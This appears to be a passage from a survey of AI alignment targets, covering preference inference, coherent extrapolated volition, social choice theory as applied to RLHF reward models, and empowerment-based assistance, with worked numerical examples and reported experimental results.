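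Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, from his confidence, that he will win. Her call fits both aims, even though they are opposites in this hand. We could tell them apart if we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But for a real person, we would first have to know which brain activity was about the cards.

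People read each other's wishes fairly well every day, which suggests that they share many of the assumptions a machine would need. So I don't think the result shows that inferring what people want is hopeless.

Designers have to judge what counts as a mistake, and people differ about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This hardly matters for one card player, but for the will of humanity it determines whether a system treats a religious community's vote against a vaccine as ignorance or as a sincere value.

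### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to idealise everyone's wishes at once, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is older than assistance games. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should predict what humanity would want after much larger changes than learning one fact, and act where the predictions agree.

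- "Knew more" means that the system corrects false beliefs, as with Fred's box.
- "Thought faster" covers both more time and better reasoning. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" takes account of how people want to change. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded, so the killing is not part of his volition.
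- "Had grown up farther together" means that the system predicts people who talk to and influence each other, rather than people who each reflect alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the system to leave options open when the outcome depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" limits it to wishes on which different people agree strongly enough.
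- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people's wishes determine which of their desires count. The system asks whether Fred wants his hatred included before it asks what Fred wants.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the result to rewrite the whole procedure, or replace it with something else.

Coherence rises with the number of people who share a wish and with how strong and settled the wish is, and it falls with opposition. Yudkowsky discounts wishes with a lot of *spread*, meaning the prediction could go several ways, and wishes with a lot of *muddle*, meaning the person contradicts himself, like someone who wants a banana only until he gets one. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but if we score strength from 0 to 1 and add the scores, sixty people at 0.1 total 6 and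 ten people at 0.9 total 9.

He also made it easier for the system to stop things than to start them. The *distance* of a wish is how hard it would be to explain to the person who supposedly has it, and distance weakens a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the system should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

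Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it and said he might scrap the idea in 2005. He had come to see the procedure as a way of asking humanity what it wanted built, and thought the coherence rules might get in the way if they made the first design too hard to replace. A later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, keeps the idea but states it more abstractly. The AI would consider all the views humanity might settle on after reflection, and replace its own code with whatever had the most coherent support among them. By 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, he considered the target far too complicated to teach to a first artificial general intelligence.

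### Writing the reflection down as mathematics

Yudkowsky's essay calls the step from facts about Fred's brain to his volition "something complicated". Three later proposals try to define that step exactly, on the understanding that no computer could carry it out in full.

Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal, indirect normativity, starts from detailed recordings of one person, such as brain scans. Christiano defines a mathematical stand-in for that person as the simplest model that reproduces the recordings, and imagines it in a virtual room with an unlimited computer and as much time as it needs. The stand-in eventually writes down a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the AI's goal is to maximise whatever that function turns out to be. The AI makes educated guesses about the result without ever running the process, much as a mathematician can have good reason to believe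 a theorem that nobody has proved. The definition doesn't guarantee that the simplest model would behave like the person in a situation so unlike her life, or that she would stay sane there.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI requires far more input, a complete causal model of the world that includes the brains of the people in it. Nobody has such a model of even one brain. For each brain, MetaEthical.AI looks for the decision procedure that matches the brain's workings, compresses the person's behaviour well, and makes her come out as reasonable as possible. It then uses the standards by which she judges her own values to work out what she should value. Interpreting people charitably in this way is the kind of added assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. It would exclude the player who always errs, but how much charity to extend remains a choice.

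In Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, a person receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing her answer. Given these two files, the mathematics searches possible descriptions of the universe, favouring simple ones, for places where the files occur. It then swaps in a different question and works out what she would have answered. Because a new question can include her previous answer, a chain of these imaginary intervals gives her far more time to think than she ever had. The last answer in the chain determines how the AI rates its actions. The hard parts are picking out the right file in a description of the universe and changing it without disturbing anything else. Like Christiano, Leake has to hope that the person does the job well.

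Christiano's and Leake's proposals require predicting only what the person would write, so they don't have to separate her preferences from her errors. As a result, her errors may end up in the answer too. All three proposals also require an AI system that can pursue a goal stated in mathematics, and developers don't build today's chatbots that way.

### Which reflection, and who checks it

Any procedure for reflection involves many choices, such as how long people think, whom they talk to and whether they may alter their own minds. A student might become a socialist if she reads Marx before Hayek, but a libertarian if she reads Hayek first. There would then be no single fact about what she would want after reading both. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith raises this kind of indeterminacy as an objection to the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of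 you would value. He also sees a circularity, because you seem to need values already to decide which idealised version to trust.

Yudkowsky's answer would be to act only where different paths of reflection agree. They would probably agree on some things, such as not wanting a plague. But somebody has to decide which paths to include, and the more they include, the less the paths will agree on. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might settle on different final ones. A less drastic reply is to idealise in small steps. The system corrects one error or gives people a little more time to reflect, then lets these slightly wiser people choose the next step. That seems a good way to fix obvious mistakes, but an early step can shift the balance between someone's conflicting desires, and two series of steps can lead to very different results even if people approve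 every step.

Carlsmith treats idealised selves more as advisers than as authorities, so you have to decide for yourself how much weight to give them. That works for a person thinking about her own life, but an AI system acting for humanity would need somebody to decide on everyone's behalf. Konya and colleagues wanted to prevent any small group from having that power.

People might also reject an AI's conclusion about what they would want if they knew more. Carlsmith compares the favourite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself with a world of happy puppies, and thinks the puppies seem like a safe choice because he can at least see their appeal. Yudkowsky accepted a strict rule for humans, that a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition shouldn't be believed if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thought an AI could go further, partly because people's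 present approval is a poor test of moral progress. Many white Americans in the 1950s, for example, would have rejected their grandchildren's views on segregation. This is a fair point about what is right, but it gives people today no reason to trust a machine that claims to know their grandchildren's views.

Checking the predictions is the hardest part. We can open box B to see whether it holds the diamond, but we can't directly observe what humanity would want after long reflection. Short-term predictions are testable. A system could forecast how a thousand people would vote on a nuclear power station after a month of study, and those people could then study and vote. A correct forecast would be good evidence that the system can predict the effects of a month of study, but very weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a thousand years. Yudkowsky's shutdown rule applies when the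 system detects that its predictions are chaotic, so it would not stop a system that was confident but wrong.

### Whether preferences are the right target at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the assumption that a person already has a set of preferences for a machine to find. They think people construct preferences as needed from values such as honesty, health or beauty. A record of someone's choice doesn't include her reason for it, which a system needs to predict what she would want in a new situation.

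People's values also don't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other. A utility function can express this only as a tie, say 10 against 10. A small bonus for moving would break a tie by raising that side to 10.1, but in a choice like this it often doesn't settle the matter. More knowledge and reflection might not settle it either, in which case her idealised will wouldn't rank the two options.

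The assistance game assumes that θ stays fixed, but people's preferences can change. Some changes are easy to accommodate because the person has only learned a fact or discovered what she enjoys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution for these changes. But when someone takes up a new way of life, her later preferences may be neither better informed nor more rational than her earlier ones, so idealisation doesn't determine which to follow. A system that serves her current preferences may also have an incentive to change them. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the usual methods of training language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as homogeneous and static.

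Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with norms for its role, and they say the people affected should negotiate those norms. They argue that developers already do much of this without saying so. People who compare answers for a chatbot company mostly judge whether they are helpful or harmless, and rarely say what they want for their own lives. On the paper's account, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone values and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It helps them choose for themselves and refuses to help them hurt others.

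Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how anyone would put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. Their own target, the norms for a good assistant, is much more modest and easier to check, because people can look at what an assistant did and say whether a good assistant would have done it. But their proposal is most convincing for systems with a familiar role. Norms for a good assistant don't determine how a system that runs a country's hospitals and power grid should divide a budget between them, and the people who negotiate norms for that role will disagree about it.

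## Combining wishes that conflict

A vote can fail to settle a disagreement even when each person knows exactly what they want. Suppose a town has money for only one of an arts centre (A), a bus line (B) or a clinic (C), and its residents form three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Arts centre | Bus line | Clinic |
| Group 2 | Bus line | Clinic | Arts centre |
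| Group 3 | Clinic | Arts centre | Bus line |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the arts centre to the bus line, groups 1 and 2 prefer the bus line to the clinic, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the clinic to the arts centre. Whichever option the town chooses, there is another that two thirds of its residents would have preferred. This loop is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

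If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result. For example, the clinic wins if the first vote is between the arts centre and the bus line. A reward function can't represent the cycle, because each option would need a higher number than the next one around the loop.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, as more people compare a chatbot's answers, a cycle somewhere in their combined preferences becomes almost certain. The problem is limited because real people share many opinions, which makes cycles rarer than they would be among people with unrelated views. A cycle among mediocre answers also does no harm if one answer beats all the others.

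### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and he set four conditions for such rules.

- The rule works for any rankings people might have, and the group's ranking never contains a cycle.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
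- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles, while letting one resident decide everything avoids cycles but makes that resident a dictator. Konya and colleagues leave the aggregation rule open, but if it uses only rankings, it will have to violate at least one of the conditions.

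Under the theorem, some rules can still be better than others, and majority voting can still work when people's disagreements have some structure. For example, if residents differ only over how much to spend, and each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces no cycles.

Arrow's rules also use only rankings, which don't show how much people care. A resident who needs dialysis three times a week and one who slightly prefers clinics to concerts can submit the same ranking. Asking for numbers instead of rankings avoids the theorem's result only if the numbers mean the same thing for different people.

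### Adding up strengths of preference

Choices between gambles can put numbers on one person's preferences. Suppose a resident likes the clinic best and the arts centre least, and is equally happy with the bus line for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of the clinic and a 30% chance of the arts centre. If the clinic scores 1 and the arts centre 0, the bus line scores 0.7. Economists call such a score a utility.

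In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used utilities of this kind to argue that a group should score outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The group's score can then depend only on its members' utilities. An even gamble between two outcomes must score halfway between them for each person and for the group, and a group score that always meets this condition must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus perhaps a constant. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this theorem to justify adding up people's utilities when aligning an AI model.

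Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of the resident's utilities by 100 would predict the same choices, so we can't tell from her choices whether her best outcome matters more than her neighbour's. A designer has to add a way to compare utilities between people. One option is to give everyone the same scale, from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The opposing wishes of the dialysis patient and a man who slightly prefers concerts then get equal weight. The entries in the Will matrix, which run from −1 to 1, are easy to treat the same way. Asking what people would pay avoids this equal weighting but gives more weight to the rich.

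Harsanyi thought people make these comparisons by imagining themselves in each other's place. This works well enough in extreme cases. For example, drivers pull over for an ambulance without first settling how to compare the patient's utility with their own. It is much less reliable when the people involved have similar amounts at stake or live very differently, and a system that serves all of humanity would have to handle such cases constantly.

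Even if people's utilities could be compared perfectly, not everyone would want to maximise their sum. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Designers face a similar choice when they combine measures of people's power. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's weighted sum on grounds of fairness. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, a sum with equal weights gives no reason to toss a coin rather than hand the kidney to one of them.

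### The voting rule inside a reward model

Chatbot developers mostly don't collect full rankings or strength of preference, because RLHF uses choices between two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that any such method is in effect a collective decision rule, even if its designers didn't think of it as one.

This rule closely resembles the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose the town drops the clinic and considers an arts centre (A), a long bus line (B) and a shorter version (C). Of 100 residents, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The arts centre beats either bus line by 60 votes to 40. But the long line gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 Borda points, the arts centre gets 60 × 2 = 120 and the short line gets 40, so the long line wins.

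Now the council withdraws the short line. The arts centre then wins by 60 points to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about it or the long line. The short line could not win, since all 100 residents prefer the long one, but its presence on the ballot determined which of the other two won. Arrow's condition about third options rules out this kind of reversal.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count when it pools choices from people who differ without recording what makes them differ. The usual model assumes that people prefer answer *x* to *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(*x*) − r(*y*))), where r is the reward. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual one, so answers that win more often on average get higher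 rewards. The long bus line wins 40% of its comparisons with the arts centre and all of those with the short line. Its average is therefore 70%, the same share as its 140 points out of a possible 200.

If residents compared every pair equally often, training would give the long line a reward of about 0.31, the arts centre 0 and the short line −1.24.

| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first option | What the rewards predict |
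|---|---|---|
| Arts centre or long line | 60% | 42% |
| Arts centre or short line | 60% | 78% |
| Long line or short line | 100% | 82% |

No single scale fits all three results, and the compromise reverses the result of the closest contest. If residents had never been shown the short line, the arts centre's reward would be about 0.41 higher than the long line's. So the reward depends on which alternatives people were shown, and for a chatbot these are usually answers that another model happened to generate.

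A routine step in preparing the data can reverse the result again. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the rest as noise. With the data prepared this way, the arts centre would win both of its contests and get the highest reward. The step changes which of the town's two camps gets its way, though few people would think of it as a constitutional decision.

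The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, although critics say that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where it does harm. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grant and 20 each gain 10, mentioning it raises total utility by 120 but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

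More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Suppose half of one population gains 3 units of utility from an answer and the other half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. In a second population, half gains 1 and half loses 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split evenly on whether they want the answer, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many are collected.

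Near-copies of an answer can also distort the reward, much as repeated items distort the sum in the Will matrix. The short bus line, for example, is nearly a worse copy of the long one. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, so that forty paraphrases count roughly as one answer. The remedy requires a measure of similarity between answers and assumes that people value similar answers almost equally. This isn't true of the bus lines, because everyone prefers the longer one.

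### How far training can fall short

The match with the Borda count assumes that training can give each answer any reward. Real reward models must score answers nobody has rated, so they combine features of the text using weights that apply to every answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They proved that standard training can rank one answer above another even though every person prefers the second. It can also fail to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, even when the majority preferences have no cycles and the model could express that ranking.

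Because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, training may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees in order to fit pairs that are more numerous or differ more in their features. Perfect agreement is rare in practice, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, but every standard voting rule respects it when it occurs. Ge and colleagues designed a replacement for standard training that respects both unanimity and majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than standard training, on both artificial and real preferences.

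*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility people could lose. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β describes how closely people's choices track the strength of their preferences. At β = 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks it only 62% of the time.

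Suppose a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining four fifths value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time, and the majority, whose preference is weak, still picks it 38% of the time. The special answer therefore wins about 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.50 of its comparisons. Every pair in the data splits about evenly, so no method can identify the special answer, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

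Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). This is about 2.5 at β = 5, so even the best method may deliver only 39% of the achievable average. RLHF has a worse guarantee. When training can change the chatbot without limit, its distortion is up to 6.4 at the same β. Developers normally set a limit, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or without bound if the pairs people compare are sampled in certain ways.

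These are worst cases for imagined populations, and nobody has shown losses close to this large in deployed chatbots. The calculation also depends on one person's 0.1 meaning the same as another's. But it shows that collecting more data and training harder can't guarantee a good average result, even if everyone answers honestly.

### Alternatives to a single reward

One alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, replaces the reward with a game in which two models answer the same prompt. Each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. Training aims for a chatbot that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the cycle between the arts centre, the bus line and the clinic, that chatbot picks each a third of the time. In the contest with two bus lines, it always picks the arts centre, whether or not the short line is available.

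Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, even when developers limit how much the chatbot changes. But it still lets a consistent majority decide every answer. If 80% of users always reject information about the Pell Grant, Nash learning always leaves it out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between these methods and voting theory are still at the preprint stage and are not yet settled practice.

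Developers could also ask each person to make more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, instead of one, can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed, if the preferences have a suitable structure. The time people take to choose may also give some information about how much they care.

Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and start from an estimate of each individual's preferences. They measure how much better or worse off each person is than if the model chose at random, then maximise the total within limits, such as a cap on the harm to any person or group. They illustrate the results with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. This is a promising way to protect people like the low-income students. But it assumes that a fixed list of features captures what everyone cares about, and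 somebody has to set the limits on harm.

For many everyday uses, developers could avoid combining preferences by giving each user a chatbot that suits them. That doesn't work for the arts centre, because one decision applies to the whole town.

### Reasons to lie

Anyone who understands the rule may do better by misreporting their wishes. In the contest with two bus lines, the arts centre loses to the long line by 120 Borda points to 140. If 21 of the arts centre's 60 supporters falsely rank the long line last, the long line drops to 119 points and the arts centre wins. If all 60 supporters rank it last, the other 40 residents can retaliate by ranking the short line first, and the short line then wins with 140 points, although every resident prefers the long one.

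In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, the rule either sometimes rewards people for lying about their preferences or is a dictatorship.

Numerical ratings are also vulnerable to exaggeration. In the earlier example of the Will matrix, closing the main street to cars had a total score of 0.04. If the baker had exaggerated his dislike of slower driving from −0.5 to −1, the average for that item would have fallen from −0.4 to −0.5 and the total to −0.05, which would have kept the street open. One person's rating counts for much less among 8 billion, but a government or company that coordinates millions of people could have a large effect.

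If the town draws one resident at random and builds whatever that person wants most, nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But an option everyone ranks second can never win the draw, even if it would be an excellent compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single AI model could reproduce the average effects of such a lottery. They also consider rules that hold a separate vote on each question the model will face and count only which answer people prefer, not how strongly they claim to prefer it. This makes exaggeration useless, but it also discards honest information about who has most at stake.

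### Whose wishes count

Someone also has to decide whose preferences go into the rule. RLHF usually uses the preferences of people the developer hires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't produce society's preferences. Konya and colleagues would include everyone for a system that affects everyone, and only the people affected for something like a local government. That is sensible for a bus line, but the people affected by a power station include those downwind and those born after it closes.

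- Children make up roughly a third of humanity, and many of them can't yet rate a statement about the future. Parents can speak for them, but a parent's wishes for a child may differ from what the child will want at thirty. Working out the latter brings back all the difficulties of idealised will.
- Future people can't vote, and today's decisions affect how many of them there will be and who they are. A rule that adds up utilities may favour a huge population with modest lives over a smaller one with excellent lives, while a rule that takes the average may do the opposite. Leaving future people out gives them weight only to the extent that living people care about them.
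- Animals fall outside the will of humanity by definition, so a pig's interest in not suffering counts only if people want it to. Including animals would require comparisons between species, for which nobody can rely on imagining themselves in the other's place with much confidence.

Neither a better aggregation rule nor a vote can settle whose wishes to include, because someone has to choose the participants before either can be used.

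### What deliberation can change

Arrow's theorem treats people's rankings as fixed, but talking to each other often changes them. Suppose the town's residents hold meetings and come to see their choice as one between culture and basic services, with the arts centre at one end, the clinic at the other and the bus line in between. Group 3 still wants the clinic most, but now ranks the bus line second and the arts centre last. The bus line then beats both alternatives by two thirds to one third, and the cycle disappears. The three groups still disagree about which option is best, but they now agree that the choice is between culture and basic services.

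There is some evidence that this happens. The political theorist Christian List and others compared people's rankings before and after deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it. Afterwards, the rankings were closer to a structure that prevents cycles, especially on issues that had received little attention. People can also invent new options when they talk. For example, the taxi driver might accept closing the main street if residents let taxis through.

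AI systems could help by drafting statements that many people can accept, and Halpern and colleagues review several attempts at this. The near-unanimous support for objectives in *Chain of Alignment* shows that such a process can find broad agreement on a suitable subject. Deliberation helps less when people already understand each other but want incompatible things. If seven members of the main church want to keep three outsiders from trading, better information may not change their minds. If an AI system runs the discussion and then acts on the result, its summaries can also influence the preferences it is supposed to follow.

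### Wishes about other people's lives

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen described a conflict that can arise even between two people who agree. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because it might do the prude good, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Both would therefore rather the prude read it than the neighbour.

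| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Neighbour reads it |
| Neighbour | Prude reads it | Neighbour reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book. The combined ranking must then put nobody reading it above the prude reading it, because the prude prefers that, and the neighbour reading it above nobody reading it, because the neighbour prefers that. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so the ranking forms another cycle, even with only two people and no majority vote. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can avoid cycles, respect unanimous wishes, and give at least two people the final say over even one private matter each.

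Collective will and individual agency conflict here. A system that follows the two men's shared wish gives the book to the prude. If it instead protects each man's control over his own reading, the neighbour can have the book and the prude can refuse it, which both men like less. The will of humanity includes people's wishes about how others live, and its definition doesn't set aside any private matters in which those wishes don't count.

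One reply is to ignore wishes about other people's private lives, so that the rule counts what each man wants to read but not what he wants his neighbour to read. This works well for novels, but people disagree about where private life ends. Some consider a parent's refusal to vaccinate a child a private matter, while others consider it a danger to the public. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some facts about the world, and that the group then rank only what remains open. This protects the private sphere completely, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it.

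The two men could also make a deal in which the prude reads the book and the neighbour leaves it alone. If both agree freely, they get the outcome they both prefer. But once the prude has the book, he would rather not read it, so the deal holds only if somebody can check that he does. An AI system that enforced such deals would serve both men's wishes, but it would have to monitor what the prude does at home.

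## Measuring one person's agency

To follow people's wishes, a system has to find out what those wishes are, and people can be mistaken, dishonest or at odds with each other. A system that promotes agency might not need to know what people want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) gives the example of heavy objects blocking a person's way down a hallway. A robot that moves the objects helps her whether she is going to the kitchen or the front door. If it carried her instead, it would have to guess where she was going and might leave her in the wrong room.

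To decide which object to move first, the robot needs a number for how much each move helps. Most research uses empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the largest mutual information between a person's actions and later states.

### Options in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with eight doors, which always open and lead to eight different rooms. If she picks a door at random and we don't see which, our uncertainty about which room she ends up in is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Seeing which door she picks reduces that uncertainty to zero, so the mutual information between her action and where she ends up is 3 bits.

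She might not pick at random, but the definition takes the largest result from all the ways she could spread her choices over the doors, which here is 3 bits. Empowerment depends on what she could do, so it stays the same even if she uses the same door every day.

Unreliable actions give her less empowerment. Suppose she has two buttons meant to light different lamps, but each lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time. Before we see her choice, our uncertainty about the lamps is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits, because the button may have misfired. Her empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, so a 10% fault rate removes almost half her control on this measure.

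Duplicate and useless options do not add to a person's empowerment. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot can open four doors for someone, but one is too small for her and two lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening two that she can use and that lead to different places.

The designer has to choose how many actions to look ahead. A prisoner and a free woman have much the same options for the next ten seconds, so the designer has to look further ahead to distinguish them. But the amount of computation grows quickly with each added step. Someone who can step in four directions has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 steps, so researchers have mostly used approximations.

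### Clearing the way

Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid, where a simulated human walked towards a goal and an assistant could move the blocks in her way. The assistant estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The assistants used for comparison inferred her goal from her moves. These are the results of 100 trials in which blocks surrounded her in the middle of the grid.

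| Assistant | Human reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. She then stood next to it and waited. They learned nothing more about her goal from this, so they never moved the block. The empowerment assistant didn't make this mistake, but its help was slower. Goal inference was better when the assistant had a short, correct list of her possible goals.

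For a test with real people, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's inputs, but its own input didn't include the flags' positions. One version was trained only on whether landings succeeded. The other also received a small bonus for states from which ten random simulated flights ended in widely scattered positions, an approximation of empowerment that takes little compute.

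Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a clear difference for a study of this size. The copilot had learned to steady the craft without being told to. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Some said the steadier copilot left them less control over the side thrusters.

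When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft has far more options in the air than on the ground, so the copilot preserved those options by keeping the player from landing when she wanted to.

### From what people could do to what they do

Scattered endings are a poor guide in more complicated settings, and they include many that nobody would choose. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used a different quantity, effective empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves. It compares two probabilities of a later state, one that takes account of the person's action and one that doesn't:

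log₂ [P(later state | current state, her action) / P(later state | current state)]

Effective empowerment averages this over the possible outcomes and adds up the averages over time, giving less weight to later moments. If she presses the two faulty buttons equally often, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the right lamp lights and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when the wrong one does. The average of the logarithms is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, which is 0.53 again. If she always presses the same button, the average is zero, because her action was already certain.

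In practice, a neural network learns from recorded play to predict which states are likely to follow a given moment, with and without the human's action as an input. These learned summaries of future states are called successor features. The difference between the two predictions is the assistant's reward, which the assistant learns to maximize through ordinary reinforcement learning.

Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human that had learned to play by imitation. They compared their assistant with the 2020 method, with an assistant that inferred the human's reward, and with one that acted at random.

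| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. In one recorded game, the assistant waited until the human put an onion in an empty pot, then followed the human's lead and added another onion to that pot instead of finishing the dish in a second pot that was nearly full.

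The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since the random assistant did as well as or better than the others in most cases. The new method's gain over the random assistant was between 21% and 40%. In the block grid, both empowerment methods did about equally well with two blocks, and the older one learned faster. With more blocks, the new method scored much higher and the older one did worse than the random assistant.

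Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do by their own standards. If people tend to pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, their average reward is at least (e/β) × √(effective empowerment), where β describes how reliably they pick the better option. The proof assumes that effective empowerment is measured far enough into the future, that people can eventually reach any state, and that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states.

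The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because it treats someone as equally likely to want her house on fire and to want dinner. The result also guarantees only a minimum average reward. More empowerment raises that minimum, but the reward people actually get can fall as long as it stays above it.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Such assistants often write a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to complete only the predictable code and leave the rest to the programmer.

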